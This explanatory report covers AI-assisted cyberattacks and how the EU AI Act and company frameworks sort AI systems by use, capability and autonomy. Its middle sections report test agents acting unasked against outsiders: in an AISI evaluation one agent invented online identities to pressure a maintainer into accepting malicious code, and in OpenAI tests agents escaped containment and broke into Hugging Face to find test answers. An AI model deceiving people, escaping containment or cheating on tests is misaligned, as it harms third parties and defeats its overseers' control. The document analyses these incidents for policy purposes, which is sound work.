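Most agents attack weaknesses that defenders already know how to fix. John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google's threat intelligence group, told reporters that attackers mostly "are still going after known, unfixed issues". CISA similarly concludes that the frameworks change the pace of attacks but not the techniques. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which has seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026, lists causes such as passwords left in published code and systems with a default login or none at all, which attackers can exploit without exceptional skill.

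A zero-day is a flaw that the software's maker doesn't know about and so has had no days to fix. Google counted 22 zero-days that attackers had exploited in August 2026, up from 11 per month earlier in the year and an average of eight per month in 2025, according to Otto. The increase suggests that attackers are also finding new flaws faster. But August is only one month, the count includes only detected attacks, and it does not show how many of the flaws were found by AI.

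Familiar weaknesses can become more dangerous in combination. Security teams usually have more known problems than they can fix, so they start with those rated most severe. The FBI warns that AI-enabled attacks quickly link several minor misconfigurations to gain full control, a route that a human attacker might not have had the patience to find. It therefore advises organisations to first fix whatever lies on a path to their critical systems, even if its severity rating is low.

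The tools also remain clumsy. After PHP's developers fixed two flaws in the programming language on 21 October, hundreds of supposed exploits (programs that take advantage of a flaw) appeared within days, but most didn't work. Google found that the autonomous tools trade stealth for speed and leave traces that defenders can recognise, though it expects the tools to improve.

### Harm that nobody asked for

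Every attack described so far had someone behind it who wanted the result. In July 2026, agents in two safety tests tried to break into or deceive outside organisations although nobody had told them to.

#### The UK test

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests new models for the government. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes an evaluation in which seven models attempted hacking challenges on two simulated networks. AISI gave the models open internet access so they could download tools. It also switched off the filters that developers use to block dangerous hacking, because it wanted to measure the models' full abilities.

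In 10 of the models' 122 runs, an agent did something on the live internet that went beyond the test and targeted real people or organisations. AISI catalogued 19 such actions. In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a real open-source project and invented several online identities to pressure the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer, who had no part in the test, refused.

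Because the models worked under the same general conditions, the incident allows a rare comparison between models in one deployment context:

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Share of runs | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 43 | 9 | 21% | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 | 3% | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0 |

The runs weren't independent, so the evidence that Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol differ is weaker than it looks in the table. Most of the actions came from one long line of activity by a single Mythos 5 agent. One agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and used accounts it had left behind. One unusual run may have made several others look worse. The estimate that chance alone would produce a gap at least this large only about 2% of the time assumes independent runs.

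The empty last row is also hard to interpret. Even if the runs were independent, zero cases in 44 runs would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 7%. The other models may have behaved better, or they may not have been able to get far enough to cause trouble. For example, we can't tell whether a model would use a convincing false identity if it isn't able to build one.

AISI gives several causes. The agents kept looking for ways to solve a hard task, and some of the ways they found involved deceiving people. In some runs, the agent wrongly concluded from a mistake in its instructions that it couldn't succeed within the rules. This doesn't fully explain the behaviour, because agents with correct instructions did the same things in other runs. The agents also had no instruction to stay away from outsiders, because AISI had not thought that models trained to behave well would need one.

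AISI also accepts some of the blame. Giving agents open internet access had seemed an acceptable risk with earlier models, and AISI did not reconsider it quickly enough as models improved. It had no live monitoring designed for the test. The behaviour began on 25 July. General security software flagged it on 28 July, and staff stopped every run within an hour of the alert. AISI has since begun restricting internet access more tightly and introducing live monitoring.

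The investigation found no real-world harm, but AISI writes that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided and that this depended on human vigilance. AISI also can't say how likely such behaviour is elsewhere, or when the agents understood that they were dealing with real people. An agent that believed the whole internet was part of the exercise would have made a different kind of error from one that knew it was deceiving a stranger, but the maintainer would have received the same messages in either case.

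#### The Hugging Face incident

In the same month, OpenAI models with reduced safeguards escaped a test environment meant to isolate them and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, to look for the answers to a hacking test. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the activity to a research model that the company had never intended to release. Hugging Face reported that the intruder had accessed several credentials and a limited set of internal datasets, but found no evidence of changes to its public models.

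Impossible tasks contributed to this incident as well. The test had 898 problems, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident. Those 198 made up 93% of the problems that the agents discussed with one another during the break-in. People usually give up at some point on a puzzle they can't solve, but these agents rarely did and instead tried increasingly risky strategies.

Experts disagree about whether to call the agents "rogue". Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity professor at the University of Surrey, says in *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) that they did what OpenAI asked, but by cheating. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, thinks the word fits if it means behaviour far outside what OpenAI intended and doesn't imply that the model had developed malicious goals. Hobbhahn's usage is more helpful for prevention. Developers can fight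 misuse by looking for users with bad intentions, but the users in both July tests were the developers' own staff or a trusted government partner.

The two incidents differ in how the agents reached the outside world. AISI had given its agents internet access, so better permissions might have prevented the incident. OpenAI had withheld direct internet access, but its agents obtained it anyway, treating the test environment as another set of defences to get through.

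### The same agent working for the defender

An authorised tester and a thief can give an agent almost the same task: find a way into a network. Only the tester has the owner's permission, and a model can't easily verify that from a conversation. The operators of the 2025 espionage campaign persuaded Claude to help by claiming that they worked for legitimate security companies and were testing defences.

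Each task that the group gave Claude also looked legitimate on its own. Defenders face the same difficulty. Italy's security team found that each action by an attacking agent can resemble normal traffic. Developers and defenders therefore need to judge the whole sequence of actions. OpenAI announced that it had added such monitoring for long tasks, and Stephen Casper, a Harvard researcher, told Stokel-Walker that it should be standard.

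When an agent has permission to probe a system, its discoveries help the system's owner. When OpenAI reviewed the July break-in, its models found further flaws in the software that had failed to contain them, which the company reported to the software's maker. According to OpenAI (2026), Hugging Face's security team and its agents had detected and stopped the intrusion on their own systems, and were already using open-source models to reconstruct it, before the two companies made contact. Anthropic used Claude to analyse the data from the 2025 campaign.

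#### Which side gains more

There seems to be no overall measurement of whether AI helps attackers or defenders more, so the answer has to come from partial evidence.

Defenders have one large advantage. When they find a flaw, the software's maker can fix it for every customer, while an attacker has to break into each target separately. But customers have to install the fix, and its publication also tells attackers where to look. A company that updates late is exposed for roughly this long:

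exposure = time until it installs the fix − time until attackers have a working exploit

Suppose a company installs updates after 14 days and attackers need ten days to produce an exploit. The company is exposed for four days. If an agent produces the exploit in one day, the exposure grows to 13 days, although the company is no slower than before. AI that finds more flaws for defenders could make this company less safe, because each extra fix reveals a flaw that attackers can exploit before the company installs the fix. A company that installs fixes within a day would benefit from the same discoveries.

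Attackers can also use agents to get past defences. Anthropic describes a Russian espionage group whose agents checked whether security products had detected its malicious software and rebuilt it until it went undetected. Previously, such a group would have needed time to get around a new detection method. Anthropic concludes that AI has shifted this burden back onto defenders, but qualifies this with "at least in theory", since a group that evades one product may still set off another alarm.

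The FBI advises defenders to automate their own response. Software would immediately cancel stolen passwords and disconnect affected computers, and people would review the decision afterwards. The defender's software, like the attacker's, would then act without waiting for human approval, and a false alarm could disconnect a hospital's records system. Automation is still worth that risk for most computers, because staff can usually reconnect a machine within minutes but can't retrieve data that a thief has copied.

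On balance, the evidence suggests that attackers are currently gaining more than defenders, mainly against organisations that are slow to fix known weaknesses. This conclusion warrants only modest confidence. Attacks that defenders stop early rarely become public, which makes attackers look more successful than they are, while undetected break-ins make them look less successful. Much of the evidence also comes from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, which sell AI and all recommend that defenders use more of it.

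The balance also depends on who can use the strongest models. Anthropic found no malicious hacking on its Fable or Mythos models, which have stricter safeguards, so the attackers in its report used weaker ones. Developers can preserve that gap by giving trusted defenders broader access than the public. The gap will be hard to keep because OpenAI expects that many other models, including open-source ones, will soon have abilities comparable to those of the models that broke into Hugging Face.

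## Sorting systems by use, by capability or by autonomy

Keeping the strongest models away from attackers makes sense only if a model can be dangerous before anyone uses it. Some researchers think models are rarely dangerous in this way and that rules should depend on how a model is used. Lawmakers have to choose between these views because the choice determines which systems face strict rules.

### The argument that harm depends on use

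*AI safety is not a model property* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024) argues that people usually can't judge whether a model is safe until they know where and how someone will use it. One of its examples is a phishing email, which tricks the reader into clicking a link but may look exactly like an ordinary message about a deadline. The harmful part is the web page behind the link, which the model has no access to, so a model could reliably refuse to write phishing emails only by refusing to write any emails at all.

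Narayanan and Kapoor argue that whether an output is harmful often depends on facts outside the conversation, and that a user who means harm can withhold those facts. If both claims are true, better training can't teach a model to refuse all misuse. They therefore want most defences to be where the harm would happen, for example with email scanners and lists of malicious websites.

They limit this claim mainly to misuse and think it applies less strongly to accidents. They also make exceptions for a few outputs, such as sexual images of children, that are harmful whatever anyone does with them. They first included fake nudes of adults among these exceptions, until a reader pointed out that a model can't determine whether the person pictured has consented. They still think it worthwhile for a model to refuse all nudes, because legitimate users would lose much less than if it refused all emails.

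Hoffmann reaches a similar conclusion from the incident record. Harm has so far been only weakly related to capability, and Hoffmann thinks it depends more on how people design, test and deploy a system. This judgement is based on cases rather than a calculated correlation. Simple software has also had many more years to cause incidents, and past incidents provide little evidence about harms that only the newest models make possible.

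### The argument that some capabilities are dangerous anywhere

The opposing argument starts from how easily models spread. When a developer publishes a model's weights (the numbers that training produces), anyone can download a copy. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, point out that the developer can no longer monitor, update or withdraw that copy. Other people can remove its safeguards, connect it to tools and pass it on. In one experiment they cite, researchers undid the safety training of a large Meta model, Llama 2-Chat 70B, for less than $200. A safety test of the original model is therefore weak evidence about altered copies.

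This argument also has two premises: a model's abilities survive copying while its safeguards may not, and nobody can control every setting where the copies end up. If even a few of those settings would allow enormous harm, the best time to prevent it is before release. Toh and Jain would keep small models meant for learning open to everyone and give the most capable ones only to vetted organisations.

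Both sides agree that determined users can get around a model's own safeguards. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that society should better protect the targets of attacks, while Toh and Jain conclude that the most dangerous models shouldn't be public. Which answer is better depends partly on how fast defenders can adapt. Email filters have had decades to improve, but many organisations that AI agents attacked in 2026 still had known, fixable weaknesses.

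In *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, Cullen (2024) replied to Narayanan and Kapoor that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system or its setting, and that blanket statements either way don't help. This position is sensible but leaves open which measures belong where.

### Testing the arguments

Events since 2024 have made capability look more important. Narayanan and Kapoor cited research they had worked on, which found that open models added little risk in automated detection of software flaws. But they also wanted testers to give early warning if AI became able to automate a complex attack, from gathering information to hiding the traces. By November 2026, Google's analysts believed they had found an attack that AI ran from start to finish. A weaker model in the same software could not have run such an attack.

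The UK AI Security Institute's July test is more direct evidence. Seven models worked under the same general conditions, and only two, chiefly Mythos 5, took unsanctioned actions against outsiders. This suggests that the result depended on the model as well as the setting, although the runs weren't independent.

The same test supports the other side, because agents without internet access couldn't have contacted anyone. In Kaya and colleagues' database experiment, the choice of database changed the rate of permanent data loss about as much as the choice of model did.

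Each argument works best in a different situation. In a chemical plant, engineers choose which valves the model can move and install an independent shutdown system, so a regulator who knows the setting knows most of what matters. Nobody has that control over a published model that a criminal is using, or over an agent that escapes its test environment. In those cases, the model's capability may be the only thing a regulator can influence, and only before the model is published or escapes.

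### Sorting by use: the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act sorts systems mainly by purpose, in four tiers:

- Prohibited uses include scoring people on their social behaviour in ways that lead to unjustified treatment. A new ban, due to apply from 2 December 2026, covers systems that generate sexual images of children or intimate images of people without their explicit consent, according to AKOS's *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a guide from the Slovenian regulator.
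- High-risk uses include hiring, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. AI that serves as a safety component in regulated products, such as machinery, can also be high-risk.
- Some other systems have transparency duties. For example, a chatbot's provider must make sure users know they are talking to a machine.
- Everything else, such as a spam filter, has almost no specific duties.

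Most of the duties apply to systems in the high-risk tier. FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation, lists these duties as risk and quality management, technical documentation, automatic logging, human oversight, accuracy and a formal conformity assessment.

Most of these duties don't apply yet because the AI Omnibus, an amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026, postponed them. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, the deadline for stand-alone high-risk systems moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI built into regulated products, it moved from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The law firm CMS attributes the delay to late technical standards and guidance and to the slow creation of national authorities.

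#### Safety components in critical infrastructure

For critical infrastructure, the Act classes AI as high-risk when it is a safety component in road traffic, critical digital infrastructure, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. AI in a power station therefore isn't automatically high-risk, and its classification depends on what "safety component" means. One of the Act's recitals, which explain the law's aims, describes these components as systems that protect people or equipment but that the infrastructure doesn't need in order to function, such as systems for monitoring water pressure.

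A learned controller that runs a heating network to save energy doesn't fit that description well, because running the network isn't a protective function. But the Act's general definition of a safety component also includes anything whose failure endangers people or property, and the failure of a heating controller could do that. The ENEOS controller, if it were in Europe, would fall outside this list however dangerous it was, because a butadiene plant supplies none of those services. Machinery or other product rules might still cover it. Paul, Weiss' *Next stop on the Digital Omnibus* reports that the European Commission issued draft guidelines on classifying high-risk systems in July 2026.

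#### Declared use and actual use

The Act generally classifies a system by the purpose its provider intends. This makes the law workable, since a provider can't predict everything its customers will do, but it also means people can rely on a system when the stakes are high without the Act treating it as high-risk. For example, people ask ChatGPT about their symptoms, although OpenAI's terms rule out medical use.

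General-purpose models make it harder to sort systems by use. Teichmann notes in *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act* that developers can adapt one such model to tasks as different as writing code, giving medical advice and driving vehicles. A regulator that looked only at use would have to classify the applications one by one without examining the model they share. The EU therefore added separate rules that sort the models themselves by capability.

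### Sorting by capability

#### The compute threshold

Regulators can't easily measure how capable a model is, so the Act uses the amount of computation in its training as a stand-in. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, which are single steps of arithmetic. For a standard language model, a common rule of thumb is:

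training operations ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of training tokens

Parameters are the model's adjustable numbers, and tokens are the pieces of text it learns from. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 9 × 10²⁴ operations, just under the threshold. Training one with 120 billion parameters on the same number of tokens takes about 1.08 × 10²⁵, just over it. The larger model would probably be only slightly better, but its developer would have to assess and reduce systemic risks, while the smaller model's developer normally would not.

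*Navigating Generative AI Under the European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains that a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of discovering that its model meets the threshold, but may argue that the model poses no systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk on other grounds, such as its test results or its reach in the EU market.

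Compute is a practical measure because a developer can estimate it before training starts, but it is a crude measure of danger. Toh and Jain warn that its link with capability weakens as developers learn to train more efficiently. They would use it only to set a minimum level of scrutiny and rely more on tests of dangerous abilities, such as hacking. Narayanan and Kapoor call a similar proposed threshold, 10²⁶ operations, rather arbitrary. In Hackenburg and colleagues' persuasion experiment, two models that were probably the same size differed in persuasiveness by more than a tenfold increase in compute would predict.

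#### Company safety frameworks

Developers test abilities more directly under their own frameworks. Google DeepMind has its Frontier Safety Framework, OpenAI its Preparedness Framework and Anthropic its Responsible Scaling Policy, and all three set capability thresholds. When a model reaches one, the company is supposed to strengthen its security and restrict how people can use the model.

These frameworks can adapt faster than a law, but the company selling the product also judges whether the product has crossed a threshold. Feng and colleagues object that some thresholds depend on whether a model can complete a task alone, and so miss a model that needs only one careless click of approval. They would rather measure how much human help a model needs than record a pass or fail.

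#### One model, two products

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November 2026. According to its announcement, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, they are the same underlying model. Fable is generally available and has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology. Organisations working in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos.

The model is offered as two products because of its capability, since a weak model wouldn't need two versions. But both products use the same underlying model, so capability can't explain any difference in harm between them. That difference comes from their safeguards and customers. A regulator that looked only at training compute would put both products in the same class.

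The arrangement also partly answers Narayanan and Kapoor. A model can't distinguish an authorised security tester from a thief during a conversation, but a company can check who the customer is before the conversation begins. This works only while Anthropic controls access. If someone stole the weights, the distinction between Fable and Mythos would disappear, so securing the weights matters as much as vetting customers.

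The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models suggests similar measures. Mondaq's *New era of compliance in the EU for large general-purpose AI models*, which discusses Anthropic's approach to Mythos, lists staged access, vetted users, monitoring for misuse and limits on publishing model parameters.

### Sorting by autonomy

#### Certificates

Feng and colleagues, whose five levels run from the user as operator to the user as observer, propose that agents carry autonomy certificates. A certificate would state the highest level at which an agent may operate with a particular model, set of tools and environment. It would work like this:

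1. The developer gives an outside body, such as a government institute or a nonprofit, a working copy of the agent.
2. The developer also submits an "autonomy case", which presents evidence that the agent acts at a certain level and no higher.
3. The outside body runs its own private tests.
4. If the results support the case, it issues the certificate. Otherwise the developer has to revise the agent or the case.

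Any change to the agent's tools or environment can invalidate the certificate. For example, giving a document-writing agent access to a database would require a renewal. This is an advantage over a compute threshold, which doesn't account for new tools. But it could also mean constant paperwork, since companies often change their agents' tools.

The tests would start with the agent working alone. If it fails too many tasks, a person first approves or rejects its actions, then gives advice, and so on until it succeeds. The more help it needs, the lower its level. One weakness is that this partly measures competence, so a clumsy agent that never asks for permission might get a low level even though its owner lets it run unsupervised. Feng and colleagues present the tests as early ideas and have not tried them out.

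#### A scoring scheme with its numbers

Companies that can't wait for certificates can score their own agents. Liu, Saxena and Asthana (2026), in *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)*, rate an agent from 1 (low) to 3 (high) on twelve dimensions. Autonomy is one of them. Others include the agent's authority to act, the number of systems it reaches, the sensitivity of its data and whether people can reverse its actions. The user also selects one of Feng and colleagues' five levels. The agent then goes into one of three tiers:

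- Tier 3 (high risk) if any dimension scores 3 or the agent is at autonomy level 5.
- Tier 2 (medium) if the highest score is 2 or the average is at least 1.5.
- Tier 1 (low) if every dimension scores 1 and the average is below 1.5.

Agents at levels 3 and 4 also move up to Tier 2 in borderline cases. Liu and colleagues illustrate the rule with typical agents, including these five:

| Type of agent | Total of 12 scores | Average | Highest score | Tier |
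|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge assistant | 14 | 1.17 | 2 | 2 |
| Transaction agent | 15 | 1.25 | 2 | 2 |
| Decision-support tool | 17 | 1.42 | 3 | 3 |
| Physical system, such as a self-driving car | 23 | 1.92 | 3 | 3 |
| Autonomous agent | 28 | 2.33 | 3 | 3 |

The decision-support tool only gives advice, and its average score is below 1.5. It is still placed in Tier 3 because it handles regulated data, such as medical records, which scores 3. Liu and colleagues designed the rule this way so that eleven harmless features can't offset a dangerous one.

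The average never affects the tier, because it can reach 1.5 only if at least one dimension scores 2 or more. Apart from the effect of the autonomy level, an agent's tier depends only on its highest single score. This makes the scheme cautious but bad at telling agents apart. None of the seven types of agent that Liu and colleagues score is in Tier 1. Even a tool that only suggests the next line of code is in Tier 2, although such tools should be in Tier 1 according to another part of the framework.

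The transaction agent shows how much depends on who does the scoring. It gets 2 for autonomy, memory and data sensitivity, and 1 for everything else:

(3 × 2) + (9 × 1) = 15, and 15 ÷ 12 = 1.25

The agent's total score includes a 1 for authority to act, which the framework's criteria reserve for agents that can only read or advise. An agent with full authority to execute transactions should score 3. Changing that number raises the total to 17 and moves the agent from Tier 2 to Tier 3. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that scoring is subjective. A company that wants to avoid the strictest controls, which can include outside validation and board approval, has a reason to choose the lower number.

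Khoo and colleagues sort agents by the actions they can take, such as running code or making payments, and treat agents that can take more of these actions as riskier. However, *Recursive Governance* (Narayanan and Nagaraj, 2026) presents a score for banks in which the number of tools alone can never raise an agent's tier. This is reasonable because an agent with twenty ways to read data may be less dangerous than one that can make a single kind of bank transfer.

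#### The argument against full autonomy

*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell et al., 2025) starts from the premise that risks to people grow as people give a system more control. It concludes that developers should stop short of full autonomy, the highest level, and keep people able to intervene.

More autonomy makes a system more dangerous if everything else stays the same, which is rare. A fully autonomous calculator is less dangerous than an assistant that drafts wire transfers for approval. Some jobs, such as stopping a turbine from overspeeding, also must be done faster than a person can approve them.

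A ban on fully autonomous agents would also be easy to evade. A developer could add one approval button, and the ban would no longer cover the agent, even if its user approved everything without reading it. Criminals would ignore the ban. The evidence better supports a narrower rule that agents must not act alone when their mistakes could be severe and irreversible, unless an independent safeguard can stop those mistakes in time.

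### The four kinds of system under each method

The table sorts the systems compared so far by each of the three methods. The use column follows the AI Act, and the autonomy column uses Feng and colleagues' levels.

| System | By use | By capability | By autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generative content tool | Usually transparency duties; high-risk for uses such as screening job applicants | Strict if the underlying model is above the threshold | Low, usually levels 1 to 3 |
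| Ranking and recommendation system | Usually the lowest tier; high-risk if it ranks job applicants | Usually exempt, because it isn't a general-purpose model | Very high, because nobody approves each ranking |
| Industrial controller | High-risk if it is a safety component in listed infrastructure | Exempt, because it is a small specialised model | Low if it advises operators; level 4 or 5 if it moves valves |
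| Offensive cyber agent | No category for criminal hacking; military and national-security systems are exempt | Strict for the developer if the model is above the threshold | Often level 4, sometimes 5 |

Sorting by use works best for the industrial controller, because an identifiable company installs it for a stated purpose, and worst for the offensive agent, whose operator won't declare one. The AI Act also does little about social media feeds, which the EU regulates mainly through the Digital Services Act.

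The compute threshold covers only two of the four systems. Unlike the other methods, it can impose duties on the developer of a model that criminals might use. But it misses nearly all the narrow software in Hoffmann's incidents, including the Dutch fraud-detection model and the Starbucks scheduler. It also misses weaker models that become dangerous because of the software around them.

Autonomy levels identify systems that can act before anyone notices a mistake. But the chatbot used by the man who poisoned himself with bromide falls at the safe end of the scale, because it only answered questions. A well-guarded controller in a chemical plant also gets the same rating as an unguarded one, because the shutdown system doesn't change how independently the controller acts.

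Combining the methods would close some of these gaps, but a regulator couldn't just add up the scores. A powerful model that nobody can access and a weak model that controls a dangerous valve need different rules, even if their total scores match.

### Systems inside companies

Laws that regulate products usually start to apply when a company sells a product or puts it into use. The research model that was most active in the Hugging Face break-in was never meant to be a product. Apollo Research's *Internal Deployment of AI Models and Systems in the EU AI Act* (2025) uses the term "internal deployment" for making a system available only within the company that developed it. Such systems may have weaker safeguards than public ones and may have access to valuable computers.

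Several developers have had similar accidents. Google disclosed in September 2026 that a Gemini model had entered the systems of three real companies during a cybersecurity test, after guessing credentials that it treated as part of the exercise. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) also reports that OpenAI's models left a test environment in May and interacted with RubyGems, a service that distributes software. The Commission has acknowledged that OpenAI did not file the report on this incident that the AI Act required.

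#### The research exemption

The AI Act doesn't apply to research, testing or development before a company puts a model or system on the market or into service. It separately exempts AI developed and used solely for scientific research. On a simple reading, the Act therefore doesn't cover an accident during an internal test.

There are good arguments against that reading. The general exemption doesn't cover "testing in real world conditions", and the agents reached real organisations. But the Act defines such testing as a deliberate trial outside a laboratory to gather data, which doesn't clearly include an accidental escape. The Act also applies when a provider puts a system into service for its own use, so it may cover a company that relies on an unreleased agent for everyday work, even if it doesn't cover a company that only tests one.

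*Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) finds four ways to interpret the Act as covering internal deployment, and several objections, of which the exemption for scientific research is especially complex. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) warns companies not to assume that a model is exempt because it stays in-house. The Commission told Soares that the duties for advanced models apply from the start of the main training run until the model is retired. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels, told Soares that there is no clear consensus, because lawmakers built the Act around products entering a market.

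The exemption exists because universities and small companies could do much less research if every experiment needed the paperwork of a finished product. That is a good reason to exempt a contained experiment, but a weaker one when the model breaks into someone else's computers, because the victim suffers the same harm whether or not the model was for sale.

#### The Commission's questions to OpenAI and Anthropic

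On 2 August 2026, the Commission's AI Office gained the power to enforce the rules for general-purpose models. It can now request information, evaluate models, restrict their sale and impose fines. By mid-October it had reportedly sent formal questions to OpenAI about the Hugging Face break-in and to Anthropic about a model that gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that both companies had already volunteered documents, which the AI Office considered insufficient.

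On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the European Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic and could open them in December or January. A spokesperson said the Commission had only sent requests for information and was still assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). As of 6 December, it had not announced a formal investigation. If it finds that a company broke the rules, it can fine the company up to 3% of annual sales.

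People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. That argument avoids part of the problem with the exemption, because the alleged breach would be the developer's poor risk assessment, not the test itself. Some lawyers doubt the argument would succeed, since the risk assessment concerned models still in testing.

Even a successful case might not prevent the next accident. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, told Soares that a provider can respond to a restriction by saying it has shut down the model and now uses a different one. Pandit suggests that regulators could instead require developers to restrict their models' internet access until they fix the safety problems. That rule would apply to the deployment context, even though developers fall under these duties because of their models'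 capability.
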